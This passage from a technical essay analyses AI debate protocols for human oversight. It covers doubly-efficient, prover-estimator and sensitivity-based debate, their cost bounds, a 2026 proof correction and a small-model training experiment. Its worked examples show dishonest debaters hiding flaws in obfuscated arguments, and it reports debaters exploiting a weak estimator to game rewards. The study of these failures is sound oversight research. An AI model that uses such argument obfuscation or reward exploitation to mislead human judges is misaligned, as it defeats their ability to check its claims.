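With K = 1, shifting every answer's probability by one percentage point shifts the conclusion's probability by less than one point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the difference between robust and fragile conclusions with a survey of 1,000 people. If one person changes their answer, the share who said yes moves by a tenth of a percentage point. But that one change reverses a conclusion that depends on whether the number of yes answers is odd or even. They consider it almost meaningless to ask for a statistic like that.

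The number of people the judge has to ask after an objection doesn't depend on the length of the argument, and in this sense it is constant. The constant is very large, however. In both published versions, the judge collects

r = 192 × d² × log 100 answers, where d = 150K, rounded up

The proof uses the natural logarithm, so log 100 is about 4.605. For K = 1, d is 150 and r is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million answers. If each answer took a minute and cost ten cents, settling one objection would take about 330,000 hours of work and cost about $2 million. The number of answers grows with the square of K, so K = 2 requires about 80 million.

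An organiser could do better without a debate unless the argument is enormous. Running a million-step argument once, with one person answering each step, takes at most a million human answers. Under the theorem's assumptions, this gives the right result at least two-thirds of the time, while the debate guarantees only three-fifths. With these constants and K = 1, the debate needs fewer human answers only when the argument has more than about 20 million questions for people.

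Most of the expense comes from how precise the poll must be. The first debater wins only if the share of yes answers is within 1/(4d) of the stated probability, which for K = 1 is a sixth of a percentage point. Suppose the true figure is exactly 75%, the honest debater says so, and the organiser saves money by asking only 1,000 raters. The poll's standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the honest debater would pass the check only about 9% of the time. Anyone who uses a smaller poll therefore has to loosen the tolerance and prove the guarantee again.

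Some of the 19.9 million comes from looseness in the proof. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound, would reduce it to about 3.3 million. Also setting d to 15K instead of 150K would reduce it to about 33,000. The rest of the proof would still hold, but with the smaller d a true claim would win at least 57.6% of the time instead of 60%, and a false claim at most 46% instead of 40%. Even at 60%, an organiser would need about 65 independent debates for the majority verdict on a true claim to be right 95% of the time.

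*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* is a computer-checked version of the proof, written in the language Lean. It counts each participant's questions separately and uses a slightly different Lipschitz condition. Its constants differ from those in the papers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust the Lean constants when in doubt. So the figure of 19.9 million comes from one published proof, and a better protocol or proof might give a much lower one. But the theorem does not provide a usable estimate of how many human answers a debate would need.

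The honest debater also has a lot of work to do, though it takes computing time rather than paid human labor. The debater estimates the probability at every step by predicting many individual human answers. In a million-step argument, the prescribed number is about 80 million predictions per step. For K = 1, its estimates must also be within about a twelfth of a percentage point of the truth, which is hard for any model of human opinion.

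When people nearly always agree, the earlier version with fixed answers is a better guide, and in that version the judge needs only one answer. An organiser can therefore greatly reduce the number of answers the judge needs by steering debates towards leaf questions on which competent people rarely differ.

### Questions that are short to ask and expensive to answer

In these theorems, the human oracle answers every question in a single step. The oracle also represents search results, sensor readings and anything else that comes from outside the calculation. Glancing at a clause and running a three-year clinical trial therefore each count as one step, and the organiser has to work out separately the time and resources needed to settle each question.

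Refuting a false claim sometimes takes little work, even when the subject is difficult. In an example from slides by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one debater claims to be able to reverse the hash function that Bitcoin relies on and supports the claim with invented jargon. The opponent replies that the program will either take more than an hour or fail on at least one of the inputs in an attached file. The first debater hands over the code, the judge's side runs it, and it doesn't work. The judge needs a computer and a safe place to run untrusted code, but doesn't need to understand cryptography.

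Other leaf questions are equally short but much harder to settle. Deciding what a contract clause means may require a court ruling. The caffeine review accepts only trials in which the intervention lasted at least six weeks, so if a dispute depends on a trial that nobody has run, settling it will take at least that long. Buhl and colleagues consider research tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days, not counting computing time for experiments. If a debate about such a task ends on the question of whether a training method still works on a larger model, the judge may understand the question at once but need a month of computing to answer it.

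A shortage of experts can also limit debate. If a radiologist recognises a tumour but can't break the judgement into steps a layperson can follow, the leaf question has to go to another radiologist. The cost of asking one depends on how many radiologists there are and how busy they are.

An organiser can often make leaf questions take less work to settle by breaking them down further. UK AISI, the institute where Buhl and colleagues work, treats the point at which a debate turns to people as part of the debate's design. But smaller questions mean more of them, so an honest debater who doesn't know where the flaw is has more steps to check. Some of the work then shifts from settling questions to finding the flaw.

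Some questions may take people years of thought. In the discussion under the safety case post by Buhl and colleagues, Wei Dai, who writes about how people do philosophy, worried that judges who face a type of question they have never considered may give a confused answer or need a lot of time. Irving suggested turning parts of a subject into formal rules, which people would check once and debaters would then use in place of further human answers.

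Dai replied that nobody can quickly become confident in such rules. He pointed to formal theories of rational choice and inductive reasoning that looked right at first but turned out to have flaws. Irving compared these theories to Newtonian physics, which is wrong in general but reliable within known limits. He suggested that debaters could argue about whether a question falls outside those limits, and the system would decline to answer if it does. Dai asked what would happen if a debate system used Newtonian physics to settle every question in physics while adversaries looked for cases where it fails. Irving accepted that his approach works only if it is acceptable to leave questions beyond the limits unanswered.

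Another participant distinguished two kinds of question that this exchange had treated as one. Some questions have a true answer that is "expensive to compute". The participant expected these to cause trouble in technical subjects sooner than in philosophy, and hoped for remedies that work in any subject. The participant thought other questions, including much of ethics and decision theory, have no true answer, and that people have to deliberate about what they want. Dai thought decision theory was far more confusing than Irving made it out to be.

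The distinction matters for a budget even if people disagree about which questions are of which kind. An organiser can estimate the cost of settling a question of the first kind, though it may be impractically high. Paying for more research doesn't settle a question of the second kind, so the organiser has to decide whose deliberation will count and when it ends.

### Writing down the three costs

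For a particular debate, an organiser can estimate the costs in advance.

1. Write out one leaf question on which the debate could plausibly end, in the exact words the judge would see. A vague description such as "a question about methodology" hides most of the cost.
2. Estimate how many steps the whole argument would have if someone wrote it out down to questions of that size. If nobody could write it out, note this, because the guarantee for doubly-efficient debate then no longer applies.
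3. For the cost of finding, multiply the number of steps by the computation needed to check one. Use a lower figure only if the honest debater has a reason to look in some places first. With one flaw and no clue, it will check about half the steps on average.
4. For the cost of following, collect everything the judge needs in order to understand the disputed step, including definitions and earlier statements. Give it to a few people with the judge's background, time them, and ask them to explain the dispute in their own words.
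5. For the cost of settling, name the person, experiment or institution that would answer the leaf question, and find out the fee and the wait. If opinions vary, add the number of people to ask. A poll accurate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 answers, and one accurate to within a single point takes about 10,000. If nothing could settle the question, write that down instead of a number.
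6. Multiply by the number of debates. Buhl and colleagues, for example, would debate an important research paper several times and use it only if every debate came out in its favour.
7. Compare each cost with the budget of whoever has to pay it. Adding them together would hide the problem, because spare computing time can't buy the judge a longer attention span.

The third step gives the least reliable figure. One critic in the discussion of the safety case expected debaters to keep improving as long as training continued. If so, an organiser would never see a plateau from which to conclude that the honest debater is good enough at finding flaws.

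Here are rough entries for four of the debates described so far:

| Debate | Finding | Following | Settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of primes below 2²⁰⁰ | around 2¹⁰⁰ steps | 200 rounds of simple sums | a test of whether one number is prime |
| Misplaced comma in a contract | one pass through the contract | one clause and the terms it uses | a lawyer's opinion, or at worst a court ruling |
| Program that reverses a hash function | a list of test inputs | one sentence | up to an hour of computing |
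| Flawed study in the caffeine review | one pass through the studies | one study's methods | a poll of raters |

If someone can write out the argument, the honest debater can usually find the flaw with a manageable amount of work, and settling the leaf question is likely to take the most effort. If nobody can write it out, finding the flaw may take more effort than everything else combined. Following the argument usually takes less effort because the judge sees only one step, but the effort rises quickly when that step depends on a lot of background.

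Suppose the caffeine review covers 40 studies and applies 12 criteria to each. The honest debater has 480 decisions to check, which a current model could do in an afternoon. A judge needs perhaps 20 minutes to read one study's methods and the objection to them. If the organiser settles the dispute by having 100 methodologists spend half an hour each on the alleged flaw, that takes 50 hours of specialist time. A faster debater wouldn't reduce those hours, but replacing "clear methodological flaw" with a more precise criterion that one research assistant could look up might.

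## Rules that ask for probabilities instead of a located flaw

Prover-estimator debate changes the rules so that the honest debater can win without finding the flaw in an argument that nobody can write out in full. One debater, the prover, states an answer and splits it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then has to show that one of those probabilities is wrong.

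*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The code is probably full of bugs, but perhaps neither the programmer nor the reviewer knows where they are. Under the older rules, a reviewer who couldn't point to a bug would lose. In prover-estimator debate, the reviewer can give the programmer's claims low probabilities, and the programmer then has to produce evidence, such as tests, that the code works.

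The June 2025 preprint on this protocol contained an error. What follows describes the corrected version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues released in July 2026.

### How a debate runs

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining subclaims, such as "the claim is true if all its subclaims are true". The organiser also fixes d, the number of times a claim will be split, and ρ, a limit on how sensitive the argument may be to errors in its subclaims.

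The prover then labels the main claim true or false, and the estimator gives the probability that it is true. The organiser randomly draws "true" with that probability and "false" otherwise. If the draw matches the prover's answer, the prover gets a starting reward of 1/ρ^(d+1).

Each round then goes as follows:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
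2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. With ten subclaims, there are 1,024 combinations.
4. The organiser draws one combination using these probabilities and applies the agreed rule to see whether the current claim comes out true.
5. The prover gains or loses according to the formula below, and the estimator receives the opposite amount.
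6. The prover chooses one subclaim for the next round. The estimator's probability for that subclaim carries over with it.

The prover's reward in round k is

ρ^(−k) × s × (o − p)

Here p is the estimator's earlier probability for the current claim, and o is 1 if the claim comes out true in the draw and 0 if false. The prover's challenge, s, is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". For example, if the estimator said 30% and the prover says this is too low, the prover gains 0.7 if the draw is "true" and loses 0.3 if it is "false", multiplied by the stakes for that round. Round numbers count down from d to 0, so the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round.

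In these rounds, the prover can expect to gain only when the estimator's new probabilities are inconsistent with its old one. If they agree, the claim comes out true with probability p, and the prover gains nothing on average whichever direction it names.

The judge takes part only in round 0. By then the current claim is a leaf question, and the judge's answer replaces the random draw. As in cross-examination, the organiser also asks the prover to restate the relevant part of its argument without seeing the rest of the debate.

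### Ten subclaims and one hidden error

Suppose a dishonest prover defends a claim that both debaters know is false, as in the factoring example. The prover splits the claim into ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, but neither debater can tell which. The prover then splits one of these subclaims in the same way before the judge answers. With d = 2 and ρ = 4, the starting reward is 1/64 and the stakes in the three rounds are 1/16, 1/4 and 1.

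The estimator gives the main claim a 0% chance of being true, so the prover does not get the starting reward. After the split, the estimator predicts that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Every combination the organiser can draw contains one false subclaim, so the claim always comes out false. This matches the 0% estimate, so the prover gains nothing.

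Each subclaim now has a 1/10 chance of being false. The prover picks the seventh, which the estimator rates 90% likely to be true, and says that this is too low. Nine times out of ten the subclaim really is true, and the estimate is too low by 0.1. But one time in ten the subclaim is the false one, and the estimate is too high by 0.9. On average these cancel:

(9/10 × 0.1) − (1/10 × 0.9) = 0

The prover splits this subclaim into ten smaller ones. If it contains the error, one of the ten is false, and again neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each a 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100 chance of being false. This agrees with the earlier 90%, so the prover again gains nothing on average. It picks one of the ten, says that 99% is too low, and the question goes to the judge. The judge answers "true" 99 times out of 100, and the prover gains 0.01 each time. It loses 0.99 the one time the judge answers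 "false", so its average gain is again zero.

Under the older rules, the honest debater would have chosen the path without knowing where the error was, and the false claim would have survived 99 times out of 100. Under the new rules, the final leaf is still almost certainly true, but the estimator has already assigned it a high probability. The prover can gain only by knowing more than the estimator about where the error is.

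To do this, the estimator needs to assign probabilities to whole combinations of subclaims. If it could only rate each of the ten subclaims separately at 90%, and the organiser treated them as independent, the probability that all ten are true would be 35%. That contradicts the estimate of 0% for the main claim, so the prover could gain by calling that estimate too low.

A prover that secretly knew where the error was could also gain. It could follow the false subclaim down to the false leaf, say that the estimator's 99% was too high, and earn 0.99. When a reader of the 2025 post asked about this case, Irving replied that the two debaters should be the same model or similar ones, and that the estimator should have access to the prover's reasoning or context. The protocol handles errors that neither side can find, but its guarantee no longer holds if the prover is a much stronger model than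 the estimator.

### When the same numbers defeat a true claim

Now suppose the prover is honest, and the main claim and all ten subclaims are true. A dishonest estimator can give the same probabilities as before: 0% for the main claim, 90% for each subclaim and 99% for each smaller one. The judge says "true" at the end, and the honest prover earns 0.01 on average. With an honest estimator, the prover would have earned the starting reward of 1/64, or about 0.016.

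This worked for the estimator because the argument depended on every subclaim. An error of 100 percentage points on the main claim shrank to 10 points on each subclaim and then to 1 point. The stakes only quadrupled each round, which was too little to offset the tenfold drop in error.

Stability describes how much an error can shrink in this way. Take the correct answers to the subclaims, and let each be wrong with probability at most ε. The errors may occur together or separately, in any pattern. The decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every ε above zero,

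probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

The limit ε applies to each subclaim's marginal probability, its probability taken by itself. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10. If each is wrong 1% of the time and no two are ever wrong together, the conclusion is wrong 10% of the time.

An organiser could allow the ten-step argument by setting ρ to 10, which would lower the starting reward to 1/1,000, well below the honest prover's 0.01. But a reward this small is no better than the honest debater could get under the older rules by choosing a path at random. The protocol saves effort only when ρ is well below the number of subclaims, so the conclusion has to survive some mistakes in its supporting evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect this to be common in empirical science and legal arguments, where many uncertain pieces of evidence support one conclusion.

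### The floor and the ceiling

The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives an honest prover a minimum payoff. The prover has to know the right answer to the question and to every subclaim in its decomposition, and the decomposition has to be ρ-stable wherever the debate might go. Then, against any estimator, however powerful,

expected payoff of an honest prover ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

This works because the stakes grow. Suppose ρ is 4 and the estimator is wrong by 40 points about the main claim. If it keeps its probabilities consistent, it has to be wrong by at least 10 points about some subclaim. That error is a quarter as large, but the stakes are four times as high, so the estimator loses just as much. The honest prover follows the largest error down until the estimator contradicts either itself or the judge's answer. By denying the truth, the estimator deprives the prover of some or all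 of the starting reward, but it later gives back ρ times as much.

The theorem also sets a maximum for every prover, honest or not. For any fixed way of playing the prover's side, there is an estimator of limited size against which

expected payoff of the prover ≤ P(correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η

P(correct) is the share of questions on which the prover gives the right answer, and η is a margin that a larger estimator can reduce. A prover that is always wrong earns at most η on average. With ρ = 4 and d = 2, a prover that is right 80% of the time earns at most 0.8/64 + η. If η is less than 0.2/64, this prover would earn more by always being right.

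This ceiling applies even when a dishonest prover uses an unstable argument made of subclaims that neither side can solve. Unstable arguments therefore leave the system with fewer useful answers, but they don't make false claims profitable.

The estimator that enforces this ceiling has a size of

O(q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²)

Here q is the number of subclaims in each split and n is the length of the question in bits. Each step may be a call to the prover's own model. The bound includes the factor 2^(3q) because the estimator has to handle every combination of answers, so each extra subclaim multiplies the bound by a little more than eight. Going from three subclaims to ten makes the bound about seven million times larger. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat q as constant as n grows.

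A small margin η also makes the bound large. If η has to be 1% of a floor of 1/64, it is 1/6,400, and the factor 1/η² is about 41 million. Because η has to shrink along with the floor, the bound grows with ρ^(2d). Checking every leaf takes about q^d steps, so for deep arguments the theorem guarantees less work than a full search only when ρ² is less than q. With ρ = 4, that requires at least 17 subclaims per split, which makes 2^(3q) alone more than two million billion.

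For the example with ten subclaims, checking all 100 leaves would be far easier. These figures come from an upper bound in a proof. A trained model might do the estimator's job with much less computation, but the theorem doesn't show that it would.

### What indistinguishability means

The estimator usually can't give the correct answers, which would be probabilities of 0% or 100%. It only has to give probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the truth. Suppose the prover sees a question, the estimator's probabilities and a list of answers to the subclaims, which is either correct or drawn at random according to those probabilities. The probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth if no test the prover can run gives noticeably different results, on average over many questions, for the two kinds of list.

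In the example, each list has one false subclaim, which is in a particular place in the correct list and in a random place in the random list. A prover that can't locate the false subclaim can't tell which list it has.

In symbols, let x be the question, h(x) the estimator's probabilities, z the correct list and z′ the random one. For every test f that the prover can afford to run,

|average of f(x, z, h(x)) − average of f(x, z′, h(x))| < δ

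The reward in each round is itself such a test, so the estimator can limit the prover's gains. If the organiser used the correct answers instead of the random draw, the average reward would change by less than δ. The reward would then measure how well the prover had predicted the direction of the estimator's error in the previous round. That is another test the prover can run, so its average result is also below δ. The prover can therefore gain at most 2δ per round on average, which adds up to η over all the rounds.

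To prove that a suitable estimator exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with one that gives every combination the same probability. They look for a test that separates its random lists from the correct ones, adjust the probabilities to remove that difference, and repeat. This is a form of gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks. The number of corrections is at most proportional to 2^q/δ², which limits the size of the finished estimator.

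But each correction requires the correct answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that their procedure "cannot be run". The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

Lechner and colleagues give a reason for caution about this step. They study ordinary debates in which debaters must learn from verdicts how the judge decides. They prove that, for some problems, opposing debaters never learn the right answers, although cooperating debaters would learn them after a constant number of mistakes. This shows that good incentives don't guarantee successful learning, though the result doesn't cover prover-estimator debate.

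### What the correction changed

Brown-Cohen and Irving describe the 2025 version as letting the estimator make each subclaim's probability depend on whether the earlier subclaims were true, with rewards growing at a separately set rate that had to exceed two. In the corrected version, the estimator gives a distribution over combinations of true and false subclaims, the debate carries forward marginal probabilities, and the rewards grow by exactly ρ. The proof and the definition of stability now use marginal probabilities too.

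An example shows why marginal probabilities matter. Suppose a claim is true if at least six of its ten subclaims are, and all ten are true. The estimator gives each subclaim a 95% chance of being true if all the earlier ones are true and 0% otherwise. Each estimate is only five points off as long as the earlier answers are correct, but the claim has a 26% chance of coming out false because one early failure makes all the later subclaims fail. The tenth subclaim's marginal probability, its overall chance of being true, is only 60%, so the prover can challenge that estimate for being 40 points off.

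Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin appear to have made the correction. The corrected paper acknowledges grants to people with the initials JL and ZX, and Li and Xun later used the same notion of stability in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, which they wrote with Brown-Cohen and Lijie Chen.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that a claim has a stable argument whenever enough independent evidence supports it. The introduction to the corrected paper still mentions this result but refers to a definition that the paper no longer contains, so the result is best treated as unproved for the new protocol. Even in the original version, the debate didn't check whether the evidence was independent, so someone had to establish that separately.

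### Which true claims the protocol turns away

In the discussion of the 2025 post, Barnes praised the technical work but said it shouldn't change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples from her 2020 experiments, where the difficulty was rejecting obfuscated arguments without also rejecting true ones that look like them. Irving agreed.

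The arguments most clearly excluded are those in which errors accumulate, such as Barnes's example of proofs that need every step to be correct. As with the ten-step argument, a higher ρ would let them in but remove the saving. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write mathematical subclaims as computer-checked proofs in Lean, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This would help only if the important questions can be divided in this way, which they describe as an optimistic hope.

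The prover also has to know the answer to every subclaim. A model may translate well from a language it learned without paired examples, for instance, without having a compact argument for the translation that a person could follow. Barnes credited this case to Christiano and gave it as a likely counterexample to the idea that everything a debater knows has a short, stable argument behind it. She allowed that such cases might be rare. She also thought that the honest debaters in her experiments might have found more stable arguments if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence.

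Jacob Pfau, who worked on the safety case sketch, proposed a test of how often stable arguments are available. The debaters would see a textbook's proof of one theorem and argue about whether it uses a certain other theorem. The judge wouldn't see the proof. The dishonest debater could offer a different proof that was also correct, so checking the logic wouldn't show which proof was the textbook's. The honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like there.

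### What the guarantee means for a single verdict

The limit on a dishonest prover's payoff applies to an average over questions, so the estimator may do badly on some questions if it does well enough on the rest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim only that the payoffs reward a prover for being right in general, not that the judge can always tell who is right. A high payoff in one debate is therefore weak evidence about that question. The average also covers a particular mix of questions, so the limit isn't guaranteed to hold for a different mix after training.

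The guarantee also requires the prover to commit to a strategy first, because the proof builds its estimator from the prover's own functions. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other finds the best response. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* calls this a much weaker condition than honesty being the best strategy whatever the opponent does, and expects it to make training less stable.

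If training does reach such an equilibrium, the prover answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, which is more than 95% when ε is 1%. But with ρ = 4 and d = 2, at most one question in 6,400 may have an argument that is too unstable, and at most one in 6,400 may have subclaims the prover can't answer. Both debaters must also be within about 1/6,400 of the best payoff they could get. Deeper debates make all these limits stricter.

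To approximate this in practice, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each prover update. They also suggest using the prover's average payoff to check whether training has worked. That check requires a strong estimator, because a dishonest prover can earn a high payoff from a weak one.

It also needs many debates. In the example with ten subclaims, the dishonest prover's payoff has a standard deviation of about 0.12, while the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is only about 0.016. An organiser would have to run more than 6,000 debates to reduce the standard error of the average payoff to a tenth of that guaranteed payoff.

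### An attempt with small language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report what they call the first full test of the protocol with language models. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of the same Llama model with about one billion parameters. Stronger commercial models stood in for the judge and answered the leaf questions by majority vote.

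They trained for up to 100 steps, updating the estimator at each step to bring its probabilities closer to the stand-in judge's answers. They updated the prover every fifth step, using the rewards from the debates. Neither side clearly learned. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 steps.

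A sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model suggests why. The prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it could read the passage. If the subclaims are irrelevant to the claim, the consistency checks between rounds reward noise.

Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives are structurally mismatched with how language models learn. Their evidence is weak. They say in the abstract that the debaters settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses, but they measured hardly any change in the prover from the original model. They also trained the estimator on the judge's answers to individual subclaims, whereas the theory calls for training it on the debate's payoff and using the judge only at the end. They compare the trained system only with an untrained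 version of itself, although they describe two other baselines.

The paper acknowledges that its results don't refute the theory and that limited computing power probably contributed to the failure. The experiment also used shallow debates and included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. It shows that small models can fail at basic skills the protocol needs, which are splitting a claim sensibly and giving informative probabilities. Whether the protocol stops obfuscation between models that have those skills remains untested.

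## Rules that bar arguments too sensitive to a few errors

Prover-estimator debate limits a dishonest prover's payoff only on average over many questions, and the estimator may need an enormous amount of computation. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun, Lijie Chen and Brown-Cohen, October 2026) proposes a simpler protocol that uses no probability estimates. The first debater splits a claim into parts and answers every part. The second debater can win at once by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers. Otherwise, the second debater picks one part at random, and the debate continues on that part.

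In the paper's example, an AI system that has carried out a social science research project claims that a certain statistical assumption is justified. Everyone agrees to accept this if most published studies on the assumption are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 studies and the first debater says that 66 of them meet this standard. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the first debater is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A second debater who picks one of the 66 at random has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of finding an error, even without knowing which studies are flawed.

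If the first debater says that only 50 of the 99 studies support the claim, one wrong answer can overturn the majority, and picking one of those 50 at random may have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. Under the new rules, the first debater can lose before anyone reads a study, because the argument is so fragile.

### How a debate runs

Before the debate, the organiser fixes a rule for combining answers (such as a majority vote), the number of splits d, and a limit ρ on sensitivity. The first debater answers the main question. Each round then goes as follows:

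1. The first debater splits the current claim into q subclaims and answers "true" or "false" to each.
2. Under the agreed rule, these answers must produce the answer that the first debater has already given for the current claim. If they don't, it loses.
3. The second debater calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the answers. If the result is above ρ, the first debater loses.
4. Otherwise, the second debater draws one subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. This subclaim becomes the current claim.

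After d rounds, the judge answers the question that is left, and the first debater wins if its own answer matches.

Each split must also be valid, meaning that correct answers to the subclaims lead to the correct answer to the claim. The protocol assumes that people can easily confirm this, which is a strong assumption in the example. If journals mostly publish favourable results, most studies could be correct and support the claim even though it is false, and no amount of sampling would reveal the problem.

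The second debater does so little that an ordinary computer program could replace it, as long as the combining rule is exact and simple enough to analyse.

### How to measure sensitivity

The measure, fractional block sensitivity, depends on the combining rule and the first debater's answers. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing all of their answers, and no others, reverses the conclusion. When 66 of 99 studies support the claim, any 17 of the 66 form a sensitive block.

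Fractional block sensitivity measures how thinly a saboteur can spread errors across the answers. The saboteur picks a sensitive block at random and makes its answers wrong. To hide the errors, the saboteur keeps each answer's chance of being wrong as low as possible. With 66 supporting studies, the best method is to pick 17 of them at random, which gives each study a 17/66 chance of being picked. Fractional block sensitivity is 1 divided by this chance, so here it is 66/17, or about 3.9.

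To calculate it, give every sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more, and then

maximise the sum of all w_B

so that, for each subclaim i, the weights of the blocks containing i add up to at most 1

The fractional block sensitivity is the largest possible sum of the weights. The saboteur should pick each block with probability equal to its weight divided by that sum.

This is a linear program, a problem of maximising a weighted sum under limits on other weighted sums. Every such problem has a dual, a matching minimisation problem with the same optimal value. The dual gives each subclaim i a weight t_i of zero or more:

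minimise the sum of all t_i

so that, for each sensitive block B, the weights of the subclaims in B add up to at least 1

The second debater solves the dual to get a weight t_i for each subclaim i, then draws subclaim i with probability t_i divided by the total weight. The weights in every sensitive block sum to at least 1, so if the total weight is at most ρ, the draw lands in any given sensitive block with probability at least 1/ρ. In the example, each of the 66 supporting studies gets a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 get zero.

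The weights can be unequal. Suppose the claim also requires that a government dataset be authentic. That question alone is a sensitive block, so it gets a weight of 1, and the total rises to 83/17, or about 4.9. The second debater then asks about the dataset in 17 of every 83 draws, and about each supporting study in 1 of every 83.

The measure comes from query complexity, the study of how much of an input an algorithm has to read. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) relates it to the smallest set of positions that includes at least one from every sensitive block. A checker who wants certainty has to read such a set, here 50 of the 66 studies. A checker who accepts a small chance of missing a lie can read far fewer by sampling at random.

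The calculation can itself be hard, because q subclaims can form up to 2^q − 1 sensitive blocks. For a majority vote, the solution follows from symmetry. An irregular rule with 99 subclaims would have too many constraints for anyone to list, so the organiser should choose rules with a known solution.

### Three arguments compared

In a chain of q steps that must all hold, each step is a sensitive block by itself. Each gets a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is q.

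A full tree with three levels of splits and 99 subclaims per split has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. If every split has a sensitivity of at most 4, one run of the debate exposes a lie with probability at least 1/4³ = 1/64. The chance that a lie survives m runs is at most (63/64)^m, which drops below 5% at 191 runs. The table compares this with more fragile arguments.

| Every split in the tree | Sensitivity | Guaranteed chance of exposing a lie in one run | Runs for 95% detection |
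|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies support the claim | about 3.9, rounded up to 4 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
| 50 of 99 studies support the claim | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 374,000 |
| All 99 steps must hold | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | about 2.9 million |

For the chain, random sampling takes more runs than there are leaves because it often draws the same leaf twice, so the organiser would do better to check each leaf once.

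If a leaf question takes an hour to settle, the new protocol's 191 runs would take the judge about five working weeks, while the full tree would take nearly 500 working years. The first debater gives at most 297 answers per run, or under 57,000 in total. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one answer from the judge, but the honest debater would have to go through all 970,299 leaves. If the second debater can predict the judge well, it could use its own predictions for most of the runs and show the judge only a leaf where it expects the first debater to be wrong.

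An argument can be too sensitive to a few errors even when each split has a low sensitivity, because the sensitivity multiplies with each round of splitting. The obfuscated argument with 1,024 assertions splits each assertion in two for ten rounds. Each split has a sensitivity of 2, but over ten rounds that becomes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so sampling is no better than guessing which assertion is false. An organiser should therefore check ρ^d, the sensitivity over all d rounds, rather than ρ alone.

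### Why one run exposes a lie with probability at least ρ^(−d)

Suppose the first debater answers the current claim wrongly, and its split of that claim into subclaims has passed both checks. Let B be the set of subclaims that the debater has answered wrongly.

1. B contains at least one subclaim. If every answer were correct, the combining rule would produce the correct answer to the current claim, but the first debater's answers have to produce its wrong one.
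2. B is a sensitive block. Reversing the answers in B makes all the answers correct, which changes the conclusion from wrong to right.
3. The second debater's draw therefore lands in B with probability at least 1/ρ.
4. If it does, the first debater now has to defend a wrong answer to the new claim, and the same reasoning applies to the next round.

After d rounds, there is a probability of at least (1/ρ)^d that the first debater has already lost or has answered the leaf question wrongly. In the second case, the judge's answer contradicts the debater's.

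This proof holds however capable the first debater is. The debater may know exactly where the flaw is and plan each split to hide it, but it must give its answers before each draw. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, a prover can gain an advantage by knowing more than the estimator about where the flaw is.

An honest first debater wins every run if it can answer all the subclaims and the correct answers keep the sensitivity within ρ at every split.

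### Why no other check could do much better

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves a lower bound on the number of questions a checker must put to human judgment. The checker can see the whole tree, question the first debater freely, get help from an honest second debater, and use any amount of computation, but it can put only m questions to human judgment. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, some other set of human answers would reverse the conclusion but change the checker's probability of accepting it by at most m/ρ^d.

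Suppose the first debater's claim is true. The checker queries each leaf with some probability, and these probabilities add up to at most m. The many sensitive blocks of leaves overlap so little that the probabilities for at least one block add up to no more than m/ρ^d. Reversing the human answers in that block would make the claim false, but the checker would detect the change only if it queried a leaf in that block.

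For ρ = 4 and d = 3, a checker that accepts every true claim and exposes 95% of lies needs at least 61 questions (0.95 × 64, rounded up). Repeated sampling takes 191, so a better protocol could save at most about two-thirds of the questions on this tree.

The bound counts the judge's own answers plus every time the second debater consults human judgment, so it doesn't contradict the guarantee for doubly-efficient debate.

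So when a refutation costs too much, the shape of the argument can be the cause, and new debating rules won't always help. An organiser can refuse such arguments or ask for different ones. These results depend on several assumptions:

- The leaf questions in the lower bound are all different. If every step of a chain asks the same question, one answer settles them all.
- Human judgment is a black box. In practice, someone who understands how people answer one kind of question may be able to predict their answers to others. The paper leaves open whether a protocol could make use of this. It considers it implausible that anyone could "read the code" behind human judgment, as the strongest methods for ordinary computations would require.
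- The tree is fixed. A different argument for the same conclusion may cost much less to check.
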